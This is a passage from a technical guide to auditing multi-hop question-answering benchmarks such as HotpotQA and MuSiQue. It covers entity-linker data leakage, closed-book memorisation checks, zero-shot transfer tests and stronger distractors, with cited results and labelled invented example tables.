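The first step is to list everything the linker takes from Wikipedia and when.

| Linker | What it takes from Wikipedia's links | Date of the data | HotpotQA links it could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TagMe, as published | Link text, link counts and a graph of 147 million links | November 2009 | Those that existed by then |
| BLINK | About 9 million links as training examples | May 2019 | A sample |
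| GENRE, version that also finds the mentions | Links in the opening sections of all articles | August 2019 | Nearly all that editors had kept |
| OpenTapioca | None, since it uses only Wikidata | February 2018 | None directly |

BLINK and GENRE were both trained on Wikipedia's links from 2019, but GENRE was exposed to far more of the links used in HotpotQA. It was trained on the opening sections of articles, which is where HotpotQA's links come from. BLINK was trained on 9 million links. TagMe's graph already had 147 million in 2009, so if Wu's team sampled evenly from at least that many, BLINK's training data would include at most about 6% of HotpotQA's links.

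The rest of the audit measures the overlap and its effect.

1. **Count the gold pairs in the training data.** For each bridge question in the development set, a program checks whether the linker trained on a link from a to b, in either direction, and if not, whether it trained on any other link to b. It needs to follow redirects, because some pages have changed their titles since 2017.
2. **Compare scores between these groups.** This costs almost nothing, but the result is only a hint. Pages with more links are more likely to be in the training data and are also easier to find.
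3. **Retrain the linker without the gold links.** For an alias table, this only means counting again. For BLINK, the training times that Wu's team reported add up to about 107 hours on eight graphics processors.
4. **Retrain it without the same number of other links.** This control shows how much of any loss is due to having less training data. The links should point to pages about as popular as the gold ones.
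5. **Run the whole question-answering system with each version.** The effect of the leak is the score with the control linker minus the score with the linker that never saw the gold links.

In an invented example, the system's F1 is 70 with the original linker, 69.5 with the control and 67 without the gold links. The leak then accounts for 2.5 points, the difference between the last two scores. Bridge questions need a separate score, as in the tests that change the graph.

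To test for the broader advantage of having seen the entity before, the audit must also remove every other link to the target pages. For their Chinese entity-linking benchmark, Hansel, Xu's team identified about 57,000 entities added to Wikidata between August 2018 and March 2021, then removed those entities' pages and all links to them from the training data.

Their test still had a leak, because they built the alias table from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia that included the new entities. On the test of new entities, the table alone was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 76.6% for their best model. That model could choose only from the table's first ten candidates, which included the right entity 78.5% of the time. Page titles in the table probably account for much of the table's accuracy, but links to the supposedly unseen entities contributed too. Removing the gold links from a linker's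 training examples therefore doesn't prevent leakage if its alias table still has them.

### Linkers that never used the links

Another option is to use a linker that was not trained on Wikipedia's links, such as OpenTapioca. It takes names and aliases from Wikidata and estimates an entity's popularity from Wikidata's records. Delpeuch trained its final classifier on news excerpts and the addresses of research institutions.

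OpenTapioca is a weaker linker, however. On a standard set of news articles, it had an F1 of 0.482, compared with 0.725 for AIDA, the best of the linkers Delpeuch tested on them. Wikidata's aliases are incomplete. When Delpeuch wrote the paper, they included "Trump" for Donald Trump but not "Cameron" for David Cameron. OpenTapioca also covers only people, places and organisations, so it would miss a bridge entity that is a film or an album.

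A system that keeps its score after switching to OpenTapioca did not need leaked links, but a drop in score could come from either losing the leak or using a worse linker. Wikidata is also not completely separate from the test, because it may record the same connection as a statement that Yorke is a member of Radiohead.

Plain string matching avoids leakage from the entity linker. Godbole's team used it to run their system on WikiHop, matching a name such as "Mumbai" to the paragraph that begins with it. However, string matching can't distinguish between two people with the same name.

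Some recent systems use a language model as the linker. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) gives the model a list of known entities with their Wikidata identifiers and tells it not to guess when a match is uncertain. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tests a model both with a Wikipedia search tool, which it can use up to 20 times, and with only the knowledge stored in its weights.

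Outsiders usually can't list the links in such a model's training data or retrain the model without them, but they can write questions from links that editors added after the training data ended. *TempEL*, by Zaporojets, Deleu and colleagues, shows how to separate links by date, using snapshots of Wikipedia from 2013 to 2022. HotpotQA's questions are too old for this test because its links date from 2017 or earlier.

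## Check whether the model already knows the answer

Training on Wikipedia may have taught an entity linker one hop of a HotpotQA question before the test, and a language model both hops. The paragraphs on Radiohead and Thom Yorke have been public for years, and other websites repeat the same facts. The training data may also include the question itself, because HotpotQA's training and development questions and answers are public.

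Prior knowledge mattered less in 2018, when the baseline was a small network that learned mainly from HotpotQA's own examples. A current language model may have learned the relevant facts in training, like Messick's pupil who has read the passage at home, so its score can include answers it didn't get from the documents.

### Answering without documents

A closed-book test checks whether the model already knows the answers by giving it the questions without any documents. The table gives exact match first and F1 second.

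| Model, no documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 12.4 / 23.0 | not tested | 3.1 / 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4 / 39.7 | 23.1 / 28.8 | 13.1 / 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5 / 53.2 | 39.6 / 49.0 | 17.8 / 29.1 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 25.0 / 37.6 |

The Gemini scores come from *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) and the GPT scores from *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026). Both papers used the same 1,000 questions per benchmark. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 3,500 HotpotQA bridge questions and 1,500 MuSiQue questions. Qwen3-32B's HotpotQA score is lower partly because the sample had no comparison questions, which a model can often answer by guessing.

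Without documents, Gemini reached an F1 of 53.2 on HotpotQA, well above the 34.4 that the 2018 baseline reached when it could search Wikipedia. Every model tested on both benchmarks did worse on MuSiQue, but models can answer some of its questions from memory too. GPT-5 without documents scored slightly higher there than GPT-4o-mini did with IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching. GPT-4o-mini with IRCoT could search all 139,416 MuSiQue passages and reached an F1 of 34.9.

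The wording of the instructions can decide the result. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), which proposes a new way for AI systems to search publishers' websites, tested gpt-5-mini on 100 HotpotQA questions. Given an empty context and told to use nothing else, the model got none right. When told to use its own knowledge, it got 67 right, compared with 86 for the full system with retrieved documents. The zero shows only that the model followed the instruction. The 67 isn't directly comparable with the scores in the table, because the paper didn't score by exact match and half of its questions were comparison questions.

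Telling a model to ignore its memory is less reliable once it has some text to work with. The full system was also told not to use outside knowledge, but it still answered 34 questions correctly without retrieving all the evidence. In 26 of these, the answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text, which suggests the system used the single-paragraph shortcut. In the other eight, the system never retrieved the last fact, and the team concluded that the model had supplied it from memory.

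A closed-book score can also be too low because some of the benchmark's answers are out of date. HotpotQA's answers date from 2017, when Buddy Hield played for the Sacramento Kings. He has since left, so a model that names a later team loses the point.

### Three things memory can supply

Memory can replace different parts of the reasoning, and the closed-book score doesn't distinguish between them.

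- **The final answer.** The model remembers Yorke's birthday, so it only has to work out who Radiohead's singer is. If it has memorised the HotpotQA question with its answer, it doesn't even have to do that.
- **The bridge entity.** The model remembers that Yorke is the singer and goes straight to his paragraph for the date. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5, when rewriting parts of a question as search queries, frequently filled in bridge entities that the search had never returned. A test of the search system then credits it with a hop that the language model made from memory.
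- **A direct association.** The model connects "Radiohead", "singer" and "born" with a date because the words often occur together, without using the fact that the singer is Yorke.

Asking the two simpler questions too, as Bhuiya and colleagues did, helps tell these apart when the model gets no documents. A model that can name the singer but doesn't know Yorke's birthday has the bridge entity in memory, so it needs only the second paragraph. If it knows both facts, it may have combined them, which is multi-hop reasoning but not over the documents. If it gets the full question right but one of the simpler ones wrong, it probably learned a direct association, memorised the question, or guessed.

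### Removing direct associations

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, studied how well models combine remembered facts when they answer without writing out any steps. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model should recall 1984 and then the United States. But Johansson's name and "United States" appear together on many web pages, so a model can answer without recalling the year.

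Their test, SOCRATES, removes such questions in several steps.

1. A program takes pairs of facts from Wikidata that share a bridge entity, such as a year or a country.
2. It discards a pair if the starting entity and the answer ever appear in the same document. The team searched 4.8 billion documents from public training collections, because the developers of most models don't release their training data.
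3. For each model, it discards questions that the model still gets right when the person's name is missing.
4. It counts only questions for which the model knows both single facts.

The score is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly. Averaged across models, it was about a third of the score on a similar set of questions without these checks. So direct associations and guessing can account for much of what looks like reasoning in tests without them.

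The ability that remained depended on the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. Its overall score was only 7.6%, mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES go through a year and only 166 through a country. When it could write out its steps, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better without written steps.

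The team could also check the complete training data of one model, OLMo 7B. At some point in training, it answered 13 combined questions correctly, and in 12 of these cases it had learned the two single facts first. The starting entity and the answer had never appeared together in its training data. Even a small model can therefore combine facts internally, but this one rarely did, even though it knew both facts for 110 questions.

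The researchers then looked inside another model, Mistral 7B, for signs that it had worked out the bridge entity, and found them more often for country questions than for year questions. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason, goes further and says that models bypass the bridge entity entirely on questions with shortcuts. The experiment doesn't support that, because it compared two kinds of questions that had both passed the checks.

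HotpotQA is probably more exposed to direct associations than SOCRATES, because Yang and Qi's team chose most of its paragraph pairs because they were linked. An article about a band, for example, is likely to say something about its singer. The 92.8% also matters for HotpotQA, since most current systems write out their reasoning. A model that does so and knows both facts can usually answer the question without documents.

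### What the raw score hides

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions twice, once without documents and once with them. These numbers are invented.

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong without documents | 320 | 280 | 600 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

With the documents, the model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, a raw score of 70%. But it could already answer 380 of those 700 from memory. The other 320 come from the 600 questions it couldn't answer from memory, so its score on those 600 is 53%.

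A second model might know only 100 of the answers. Given the documents, it still gets those 100 right and answers 600 of the other 900 correctly. Its raw score is also 70%, but it correctly answers 67% of the questions it didn't already know. The second model is the better choice for reading unfamiliar documents, but the raw scores don't show this.

Subtracting the two totals for the first model gives 70 − 40 = 30 points. This understates the documents' effect, because they corrected 320 answers and spoiled 20. Poor passages can be worse than none. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Jenkins and colleagues found that a single search lowered Gemini's exact match score from 39.6 to 36.1.

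The 320 may still include questions that the model answered without multi-hop reasoning, because it already knew the bridge entity or found the answer in one paragraph. The 380 may include questions that the model answered by reading the text, even if it also remembered the facts. Lucky guesses make the table less accurate too, especially on yes or no questions. Asking each question several times helps to identify them.

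Papers usually publish only the totals, which don't determine the four cells. Gemini scored 39.5% exact match on HotpotQA without documents and 63.1% with the search system that Jenkins and colleagues built. If search never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Gemini got (63.1 − 39.5) / (100 − 39.5) = 39% of the questions it had missed without documents right. If search made as many correct answers wrong as the totals allow, that figure would be 100%. The first assumption is much more plausible.

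On the same assumption, Gemini got (50.5 − 17.8) / (100 − 17.8) = 40% of the unknown MuSiQue questions right. Most or all of the gap between its raw scores, 63.1 on HotpotQA and 50.5 on MuSiQue, may come from how much of each benchmark it remembers rather than from HotpotQA being easier. A paper could settle this by publishing the four counts, which requires one extra run without documents.

Two models should be compared only on questions that neither can answer from memory. If the questions are filtered separately for each model, the model that answers more from memory is left with a smaller and more obscure set.

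### Why a user may not mind

For a user who just wants to know when Radiohead's singer was born, a correct answer from memory is quicker and cheaper than a search. *From Crawled to Published* also tested an assistant that could search the web or answer directly. When the assistant could choose, it gave 32% of its HotpotQA answers from memory, without citing a page. It got 83.0% of the questions right, compared with 85.7% when it had to search every time, so using memory lowered its accuracy only slightly on these Wikipedia trivia questions.

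This is a good reply if the score is supposed to predict how useful an assistant is for general knowledge. It doesn't apply to private documents or last week's news, which the model cannot have memorised. The same assistant gave only 3% of its answers from memory on questions about company financial filings. HotpotQA was also meant to isolate an ability other than knowing the facts.

Memory also matters less when researchers compare search methods that all use the same language model. Kim and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini for this reason, although stronger models were available. As a further check, they required their system to cite a document for each answer on 634 MuSiQue questions, and its F1 fell only from 61.9 to 61.7. But a model can remember an answer and then find a document to cite for it. Results from a weaker model also may not hold for the models people now use.

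### Keeping memory out of the test

The easiest remedy is to drop the questions that models can already answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that must combine information from long case files, gave 1,604 questions to three models without the files and flagged for removal any question that at least two answered correctly. The models could decline to answer when unsure, so the filter probably missed some questions whose answers they half remembered. A newer model may also know answers that these three didn't. Low closed-book scores from the same three models on the remaining questions are not evidence that the benchmark can't be answered from memory, because the filter keeps only questions that most of them failed to answer.

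Jenkins and colleagues keep every question but give it a weight. They ask the model each question ten times without documents. If r is the share of correct answers, the weight is

w = −log₂ r

A question that the model always gets right has a weight of 0, one that it gets right half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it gets right once in ten has a weight of 3.3. If the model never gets a question right, the formula gives an infinite weight, so the weights need an upper limit. The weights are used to calculate how much text a system processes per correct answer, but they could also be applied to accuracy. The method requires ten extra answers per question, and the weights depend on which model gives those answers. Replacing Gemini with Claude Sonnet 5 for this step did not change the ranking of systems on MuSiQue.

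Another option is to rename the entities. A program could replace Radiohead with "Glass Harbour" and Yorke with "Daniel Varley" throughout the question and the paragraphs. Welbl and colleagues did something similar when they replaced WikiHop's answer options with placeholders. Renaming keeps the structure of each question, so the original and renamed versions can be compared fairly. But the program has to catch every nickname and abbreviation, and the model may still recognize the band from an album title or a date.

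If the program also changes the date of birth, a model that recognises Yorke must answer from either the text or its memory. Jenkins and colleagues saw this conflict even with unaltered text. When they read 50 of their system's errors on MuSiQue, one recurring cause was that the model had answered from memory instead of the retrieved evidence.

Invented documents, such as NeoQA's fictional news, keep models from answering from memory, but later models may see them in training once they are public. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tested models on 402 NeoQA questions and 1,246 MuSiQue questions, each with two gold documents among 18. The position of the gold documents affected accuracy much more on MuSiQue. This difference can't be attributed to memory, because NeoQA also asks about events instead of chains of entities and is scored differently.

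Using documents newer than the model's training data means nobody has to invent a fictional world. But someone has to keep replacing the documents as newer models train on them, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Both facts needed to answer a question also have to be new. For example, a model asked where Radiohead's singer recorded an album last month can still identify Thom Yorke from memory.

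Obscure documents can work as well as new ones for writing questions a model can't answer from memory. In the tests for *From Crawled to Published*, gpt-5-mini working from memory answered none of the questions that each covered one financial filing, and 6% of those that compared companies. But the full system got 17 of the 50 comparisons right without retrieving all the evidence. The questions listed the candidate companies, and in 12 of the 17 cases the correct company's name appeared in the retrieved text. In the other five, the model picked the right company without seeing any text about it. A benchmark that no model has memorised can still have shortcuts, so it also needs the single-paragraph and deletion tests.

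## Test the trained system on another benchmark

The single-hop, deletion and closed-book tests all use questions from one benchmark. Researchers can also train a system on HotpotQA and then run it, with no further training, on multi-hop questions that other people produced in a different way. This is called zero-shot transfer. The ability to use one document to find or interpret another should carry over to the new questions, but habits that only suit HotpotQA, such as always stopping after two paragraphs, should lower the system's score.

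But a score can also fall for reasons that have little to do with combining documents.

- **Answer format.** HotpotQA mostly wants a short phrase copied from the text. A system that has learned this style may give a correct answer in a form that another benchmark marks wrong.
- **Number of steps.** A system that has only seen two-step questions may stop too early on longer ones.
- **Text style.** Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, tested this with one set of trivia questions and two kinds of text. A BERT model that had trained with Google search snippets got 60.7% of answers exactly right on snippets. One that had trained with Wikipedia pages got 48.4%.
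- **Harder retrieval.** The second benchmark may have more documents to search, or its paragraphs may share fewer words with the questions.

A high score on the second benchmark is also ambiguous, because two benchmarks can have the same shortcut. Picking the only candidate of the right type works wherever the distractors are weak, and a language model can use what it memorized from Wikipedia on every benchmark based on Wikipedia.

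### From HotpotQA to WikiHop

Godbole and colleagues trained their entity-based retriever on HotpotQA and ran it unchanged on WikiHop. WikiHop supplies about 14 paragraphs with each question, so the retriever only had to rank them. They compared it with BM25 and with a BERT re-ranker that was also trained on HotpotQA but scores each paragraph separately. The table gives the share of questions for which each method ranked all the needed paragraphs in its top two or top five.

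| Method | WikiHop, first 2 | WikiHop, first 5 | HotpotQA, first 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word search) | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| BERT re-ranker, trained on HotpotQA | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Entity-based model, trained on HotpotQA | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Transfer to WikiHop was weak when the methods retrieved two paragraphs, and even the best one failed on nine questions out of ten. Some of these failures were unavoidable because some WikiHop questions require three documents. With five paragraphs, the entity-based model partly succeeded, beating word search by 11 points without having seen a WikiHop question. The BERT re-ranker, which had beaten word search by eight points on HotpotQA, did slightly worse than word search on WikiHop.

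The entity-based model's lead over word search still fell from 29 points on HotpotQA to 11 on WikiHop. It also scored lower on WikiHop, even though it chose from about 14 paragraphs there and searched more than five million on HotpotQA. Five paragraphs picked at random from 14 would include a particular pair about 11% of the time.

Some of the 11 points may come from the rule that joins paragraphs through shared names, not from training. Godbole's team wrote that rule themselves, and it works on WikiHop whether or not the model has trained on HotpotQA. Testing an untrained version of the system would have shown how much the rule contributes. The team also didn't train a version on WikiHop, so there is no way to tell what a good score would have been.

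Talmor and Berant did make that comparison, for a BERT model that answers questions instead of ranking paragraphs. On WikiHop, the model answered 10.2% of the questions exactly right after training on HotpotQA and 52.9% after training on WikiHop itself. Models trained on trivia questions scored up to 12.6%, so training on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions gave no advantage.

They blame the wording of WikiHop's questions, which are not sentences but database facts with the object left out. As evidence, they report that the HotpotQA-trained model's score rose to 49.3% after training on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples. This shows that the model could learn WikiHop, but not that it could already combine documents and had failed only because of the questions' wording. The extra training could also have taught it WikiHop's own shortcuts.

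Talmor and Berant's other results support the view that surface similarity matters most. The last column below is the score after training on HotpotQA divided by the score after training on the target benchmark.

| Benchmark tested | What it contains | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on the benchmark itself | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | questions on one Wikipedia passage | 54.5 | 78.0 | 70% |
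| ComplexWebQuestions | multi-hop questions on web snippets | 15.5 | 27.1 | 57% |
| NewsQA | questions on one news article | 25.6 | 46.0 | 56% |
| WikiHop | multi-hop questions on Wikipedia | 10.2 | 52.9 | 19% |

The HotpotQA-trained model kept the largest share of its score on SQuAD. Most SQuAD questions need only one paragraph, but crowd workers wrote them about Wikipedia, as they did for HotpotQA. A SQuAD-trained model scored 11.8 on HotpotQA, about half the 24.2 of a model trained on HotpotQA. (Both scores are low because the models read ten retrieved paragraphs, which often did not include a gold paragraph.) Sharing a question style therefore helped more than sharing the multi-hop label.

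Models of this period normally lose some of their score when tested on another benchmark. Across the benchmarks in the study, even a model trained on the best alternative training set scored 31.5% below one trained on the target benchmark.

### Retraining the same design

Researchers sometimes present results on several benchmarks as evidence that a method generalises, even though they retrained it for each one. In *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*, Asai's team reported good results on HotpotQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions with the same system design, and concluded that the method was robust. But they trained the retriever on each benchmark's own marked evidence paragraphs, and used linked pages as examples of wrong paragraphs only for multi-hop questions.

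This shows that the design can learn to answer different kinds of questions, which is useful to someone with training data for their own documents, but not that anything the system learned from HotpotQA works elsewhere. Qi's team later tested whether Asai's system transfers by running the published HotpotQA-trained version on longer questions.

### Questions with three or more steps

Qi and colleagues built a benchmark called BeerQA from SQuAD questions, HotpotQA questions and 530 new ones that need at least three Wikipedia pages. One new question asks how many counties are on the island that contains the fictional town in the novel with the character Daisy Buchanan, without naming the novel or the island. A reader has to identify the novel as *The Great Gatsby* and the island as Long Island, then find that it has four counties.

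SQuAD came with full articles and HotpotQA with opening paragraphs, so a system could have used the form of the text to tell whether a question needed one step or two. To prevent this, the team moved all the questions to a single 2020 copy of Wikipedia.

Their system, IRRR, trained on the SQuAD and HotpotQA questions and saw no question with three or more steps until the test.

| Test questions | Exact match | F1 |
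|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 60.6 | 67.5 |
| HotpotQA | 58.6 | 69.9 |
| Three or more steps | 33.0 | 39.6 |

Some of the fall is expected because the new questions have an extra step. Suppose IRRR gets each step right with the same probability and needs every step to answer. A score of 58.6% on two steps implies a probability of 0.766 per step, since 0.766² = 0.586. Three steps would then give 0.766³ = 0.449, or 44.9%. IRRR scored well below that, at 33.0%, so something besides the extra step made the longer questions harder. Shortcuts may have raised the HotpotQA score, which would make the true success rate per step lower than 0.766. The new questions may also be harder to read. Nobody has trained a version of IRRR on questions of this length, so we can't tell from this test how much of the fall comes from harder questions and how much from a failure to transfer.

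Qi's team also compared IRRR with Asai's system on HotpotQA's own collection of paragraphs.

| System | Trained on | HotpotQA, exact match | Three or more steps, exact match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asai's graph retriever | HotpotQA | 60.0 | 27.2 | 45% |
| IRRR | HotpotQA | 65.2 | 29.2 | 45% |
| IRRR | HotpotQA and SQuAD | 65.7 | 32.5 | 49% |

Qi and colleagues describe a large margin over Asai's system and conclude that IRRR generalises well to longer questions. But when both systems had trained only on HotpotQA, the margin was two points, or about 11 of the 530 questions, and each system's score on the longer questions was 45% of its HotpotQA score. Adding SQuAD to the training data made a bigger difference, perhaps because a system that sees questions of different lengths learns when to stop searching. IRRR also had some practice with longer searches, because the team sometimes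 put a wrong paragraph into a training example to teach the system to recover.

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, ran a question-answering system on MuSiQue, whose questions have two to four steps, and had a language model judge whether the paragraphs retrieved so far contained the fact needed for each step. The judge found the fact for 68.5% of first steps, 43.7% of second steps, 30.7% of third steps and 18.5% of fourth steps. In 30.7% of all steps, the system had not found the marked paragraph. In another 27.3%, it had found the paragraph, but the judge did not find the fact in the retrieved paragraphs. A system that does badly on MuSiQue after training on HotpotQA may therefore be failing before it has to combine any facts, either because it doesn't find the right paragraphs or because the paragraphs don't state the facts clearly.

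Mo's team then trained a small model on MuSiQue to predict when the needed fact was missing, so that the system could search again. This model transferred to HotpotQA without retraining, raising accuracy from 48.1% to 53.2% while triggering a new search at 30.7% of the steps. Searching again at every step raised accuracy to 57.1%. If the gain were proportional to the number of extra searches, searching again at a random 30.7% of the steps would have added about 2.8 points. The model added 5.1, so it probably picked out steps where a search would help.

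Always searching again, for example, suits HotpotQA but not every other benchmark. On MuSiQue's three-step questions, it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, apparently because the unnecessary paragraphs misled the system later. Searching only where the predictor found a gap raised accuracy by 2.1 points on the same questions.

The predictor barely improved accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 78.8% to 78.9%. Mo's team retrained it on 2WikiMultihopQA and still got 78.9%. They think the first search already finds enough on this benchmark because its questions are about well-known entities. Without the retrained version, they could not have told whether the predictor had failed to transfer or the benchmark left little room to improve.

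### Search agents that trained on one benchmark

Transfer has looked much better since 2025 for search agents, which are language models that decide when to search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained one on a mixture of HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The agent writes some reasoning, sends a query to a search engine, reads the three passages returned, and repeats this until it gives an answer. It is trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. An attempt succeeds if its final answer exactly matches the reference, so nobody has to label the correct steps.

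In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar method but trained only on MuSiQue. Both teams tested on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a set of 125 handwritten two-step questions that a popular search engine could not answer. The table gives exact match scores for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first two rows come from Jin's team.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
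|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no extra training | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| Same training as Search-R1, but no search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| Search-R1, trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| ReSearch, trained on MuSiQue | 40.6 | 44.7 | 21.7 | 43.2 |

Search-R1 had trained on HotpotQA and ReSearch on MuSiQue, so each agent's score on its own training benchmark gives a rough baseline for the other. Search-R1 scored 19.6 on MuSiQue, 90% of ReSearch's score. ReSearch scored 40.6 on HotpotQA, 94% of Search-R1's score. Search-R1's gain over a single search was also about as large on the three benchmarks it hadn't trained on as on HotpotQA.

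Unfamiliar answer formats don't seem to have lowered ReSearch's scores much. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, ReSearch got 60.3% right on HotpotQA and 32.2% on MuSiQue. Exact match marked about a third of these correct answers wrong on each benchmark, although ReSearch had trained on only one of them.

However, the 90% and 94% are less reliable than they look, because ReSearch received five passages per search instead of three and the two teams used different reinforcement learning algorithms. When both teams started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 scored 14.6 on MuSiQue, or 65% of ReSearch's 22.3. ReSearch also beat Search-R1 on HotpotQA by 43.5 to 37.0, even though only Search-R1 had trained on HotpotQA. When Jin's team trained Search-R1 with the algorithm that ReSearch uses, its MuSiQue score fell from 19.6 to 12.5. A different training setup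 can move the score by seven points, so a gap of two or three points between training sets means little.

Transfer also failed in one case. A smaller version of Search-R1, with 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, scored 4.9 on MuSiQue and 8.8 on Bamboogle, almost the same as the untrained model with a single search. The same small model scored 22.4 on Bamboogle after training without any search. When training with search started from the instruction-following version, the small model reached 10.3 on MuSiQue and 26.4 on Bamboogle.

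The second row of the table is a control for memory. The 7-billion-parameter model trained without search read no documents, but it scored 29.6 on Bamboogle and 27.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA, around 70% of Search-R1's scores. On MuSiQue it reached 42% of Search-R1's score. MuSiQue is therefore the best of the three for testing whether the ability to search and combine information has transferred.

All four benchmarks are based on Wikipedia, and both agents searched a 2018 copy of it. The results show that the agents can handle questions constructed in different ways about the same collection, but not that they would do as well on contracts or medical records. Qwen2.5's original training data may also have included some of the public benchmark questions. The ReSearch paper therefore goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that its agent learned an ability "independent of specific knowledge or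 multi-hop patterns".

### Training on invented questions about contracts

A model can be trained in multi-hop reasoning on questions written by a language model as well as on a benchmark's training questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose closed-book scores for Qwen3-32B appear above, trained that model on 80,000 such generated questions about legal contracts. A program found chains of related clauses, and Gemini or DeepSeek wrote a question and answer for each chain.

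| Qwen3-32B, F1 without documents | Contract questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after training on Gemini's questions | +16.9 | +0.56 | +0.51 |
| Gain after training on DeepSeek's questions | +18.2 | +0.59 | +0.47 |

The gains on HotpotQA are statistically detectable but tiny, and those on MuSiQue could be due to chance. The team concludes that the model mostly learned the style of the contract answers. For example, after training on Gemini's questions, it ended 89% of its answers with the code numbers of supporting clauses, but it named only 2.3% of the correct clauses. When the prompt included retrieved contract text, which should have made citing easier, it gave codes in only 8% of answers.

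The transfer test was also limited because the model answered the HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions without documents. The test could detect better use of remembered facts but not better reading of several paragraphs. Ruling out a gain in reading would require a run with the gold paragraphs supplied.

The same study also shows how easily a transfer test can overstate how well a model generalizes when the two sets of questions are built alike. The model trained on DeepSeek's questions scored 38.3 on Gemini's test questions, almost the same as the 38.6 of the model trained on Gemini's. But the same program had chosen the clauses for both sets, all from the same collection of contracts.

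### How to design the test

The second benchmark needs different sources and a different construction procedure from the first. The test should give every system the same search engine, number of passages and instructions. Running the systems again with the gold paragraphs supplied shows how much of any drop in score comes from search.

1. **Train the same system on the target benchmark.** Dividing the transferred score by this baseline gives the share kept, as in the comparison of HotpotQA with SQuAD and WikiHop.
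2. **Transfer a single-hop model as well.** It should train on the same source benchmark. If it does as well on the target as the full system, whatever transferred did not require combining paragraphs.
3. **Report results by number of steps.** A fall on two-step questions can't be due to longer chains, so it points to one of the other causes.
4. **Repeat the training several times and test in both directions.** This shows whether a difference is larger than the variation between runs.

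Here is an invented set of F1 scores for a system that moves from HotpotQA to a benchmark with longer questions.

| System | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, trained on HotpotQA | 54 | 38 | 25 |
| Full system, trained on the target | 60 | 50 | 42 |
| Single-hop model, trained on HotpotQA | 40 | 33 | 24 |
| Share kept by the full system | 90% | 76% | 60% |

On two-step questions, the system keeps most of its score and beats the single-hop model, which can't combine paragraphs, by 14 points. This is good evidence that an ability to combine paragraphs has transferred. On four-step questions, the system keeps 60% of the baseline but beats the single-hop model by only one point. Averaging the three columns would give a share of 77% and hide this difference between two-step and four-step questions.

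The baseline can also mislead, because a system trained on the target benchmark learns that benchmark's shortcuts, which raises its score and makes transfer look worse than it is. Training a single-hop model on the target as well shows how much of that score the shortcuts can account for.

This test requires knowing what the system trained on, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose. Without that information, a good score on a second benchmark can't count as evidence of transfer.

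## Change the context so that shortcuts fail

Replacing HotpotQA's questions would take a lot of work. It is easier to keep the questions and change the paragraphs supplied with them, so that a system that skips a reasoning step gets a wrong answer.

### Let a single-hop model choose the distractors

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min's team found that 35% of bridge questions needed only one paragraph because the distractors were weak. They also tried to find better distractors automatically.

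1. A TF-IDF search finds the 50 opening paragraphs on Wikipedia that are most similar to the question.
2. Single-paragraph BERT reads each of the 50 and scores how likely it is to contain the answer.
3. The eight paragraphs that the model finds most tempting become the new distractors.

Only 9.82% of the new distractors were the same as the old ones. In a second version, the team kept only candidates of the same type (such as people) as the gold paragraphs before picking the eight. They then tested the model both as it was and after retraining it on distractors picked by the first method.

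| Distractors in the test | F1, trained on the original distractors | F1, retrained on the new distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Picked by the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Picked by the model, same type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

Retraining recovered about two thirds of the drop in both versions. The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it must have found other clues that separate the answer paragraph from the new distractors rather than learned to combine paragraphs. Most of the original drop therefore came from testing the model on distractors unlike those it had trained on, and only the remaining seven to nine points reflect a harder test. Showing that stronger distractors remove the shortcut requires retraining a single-hop model on them.

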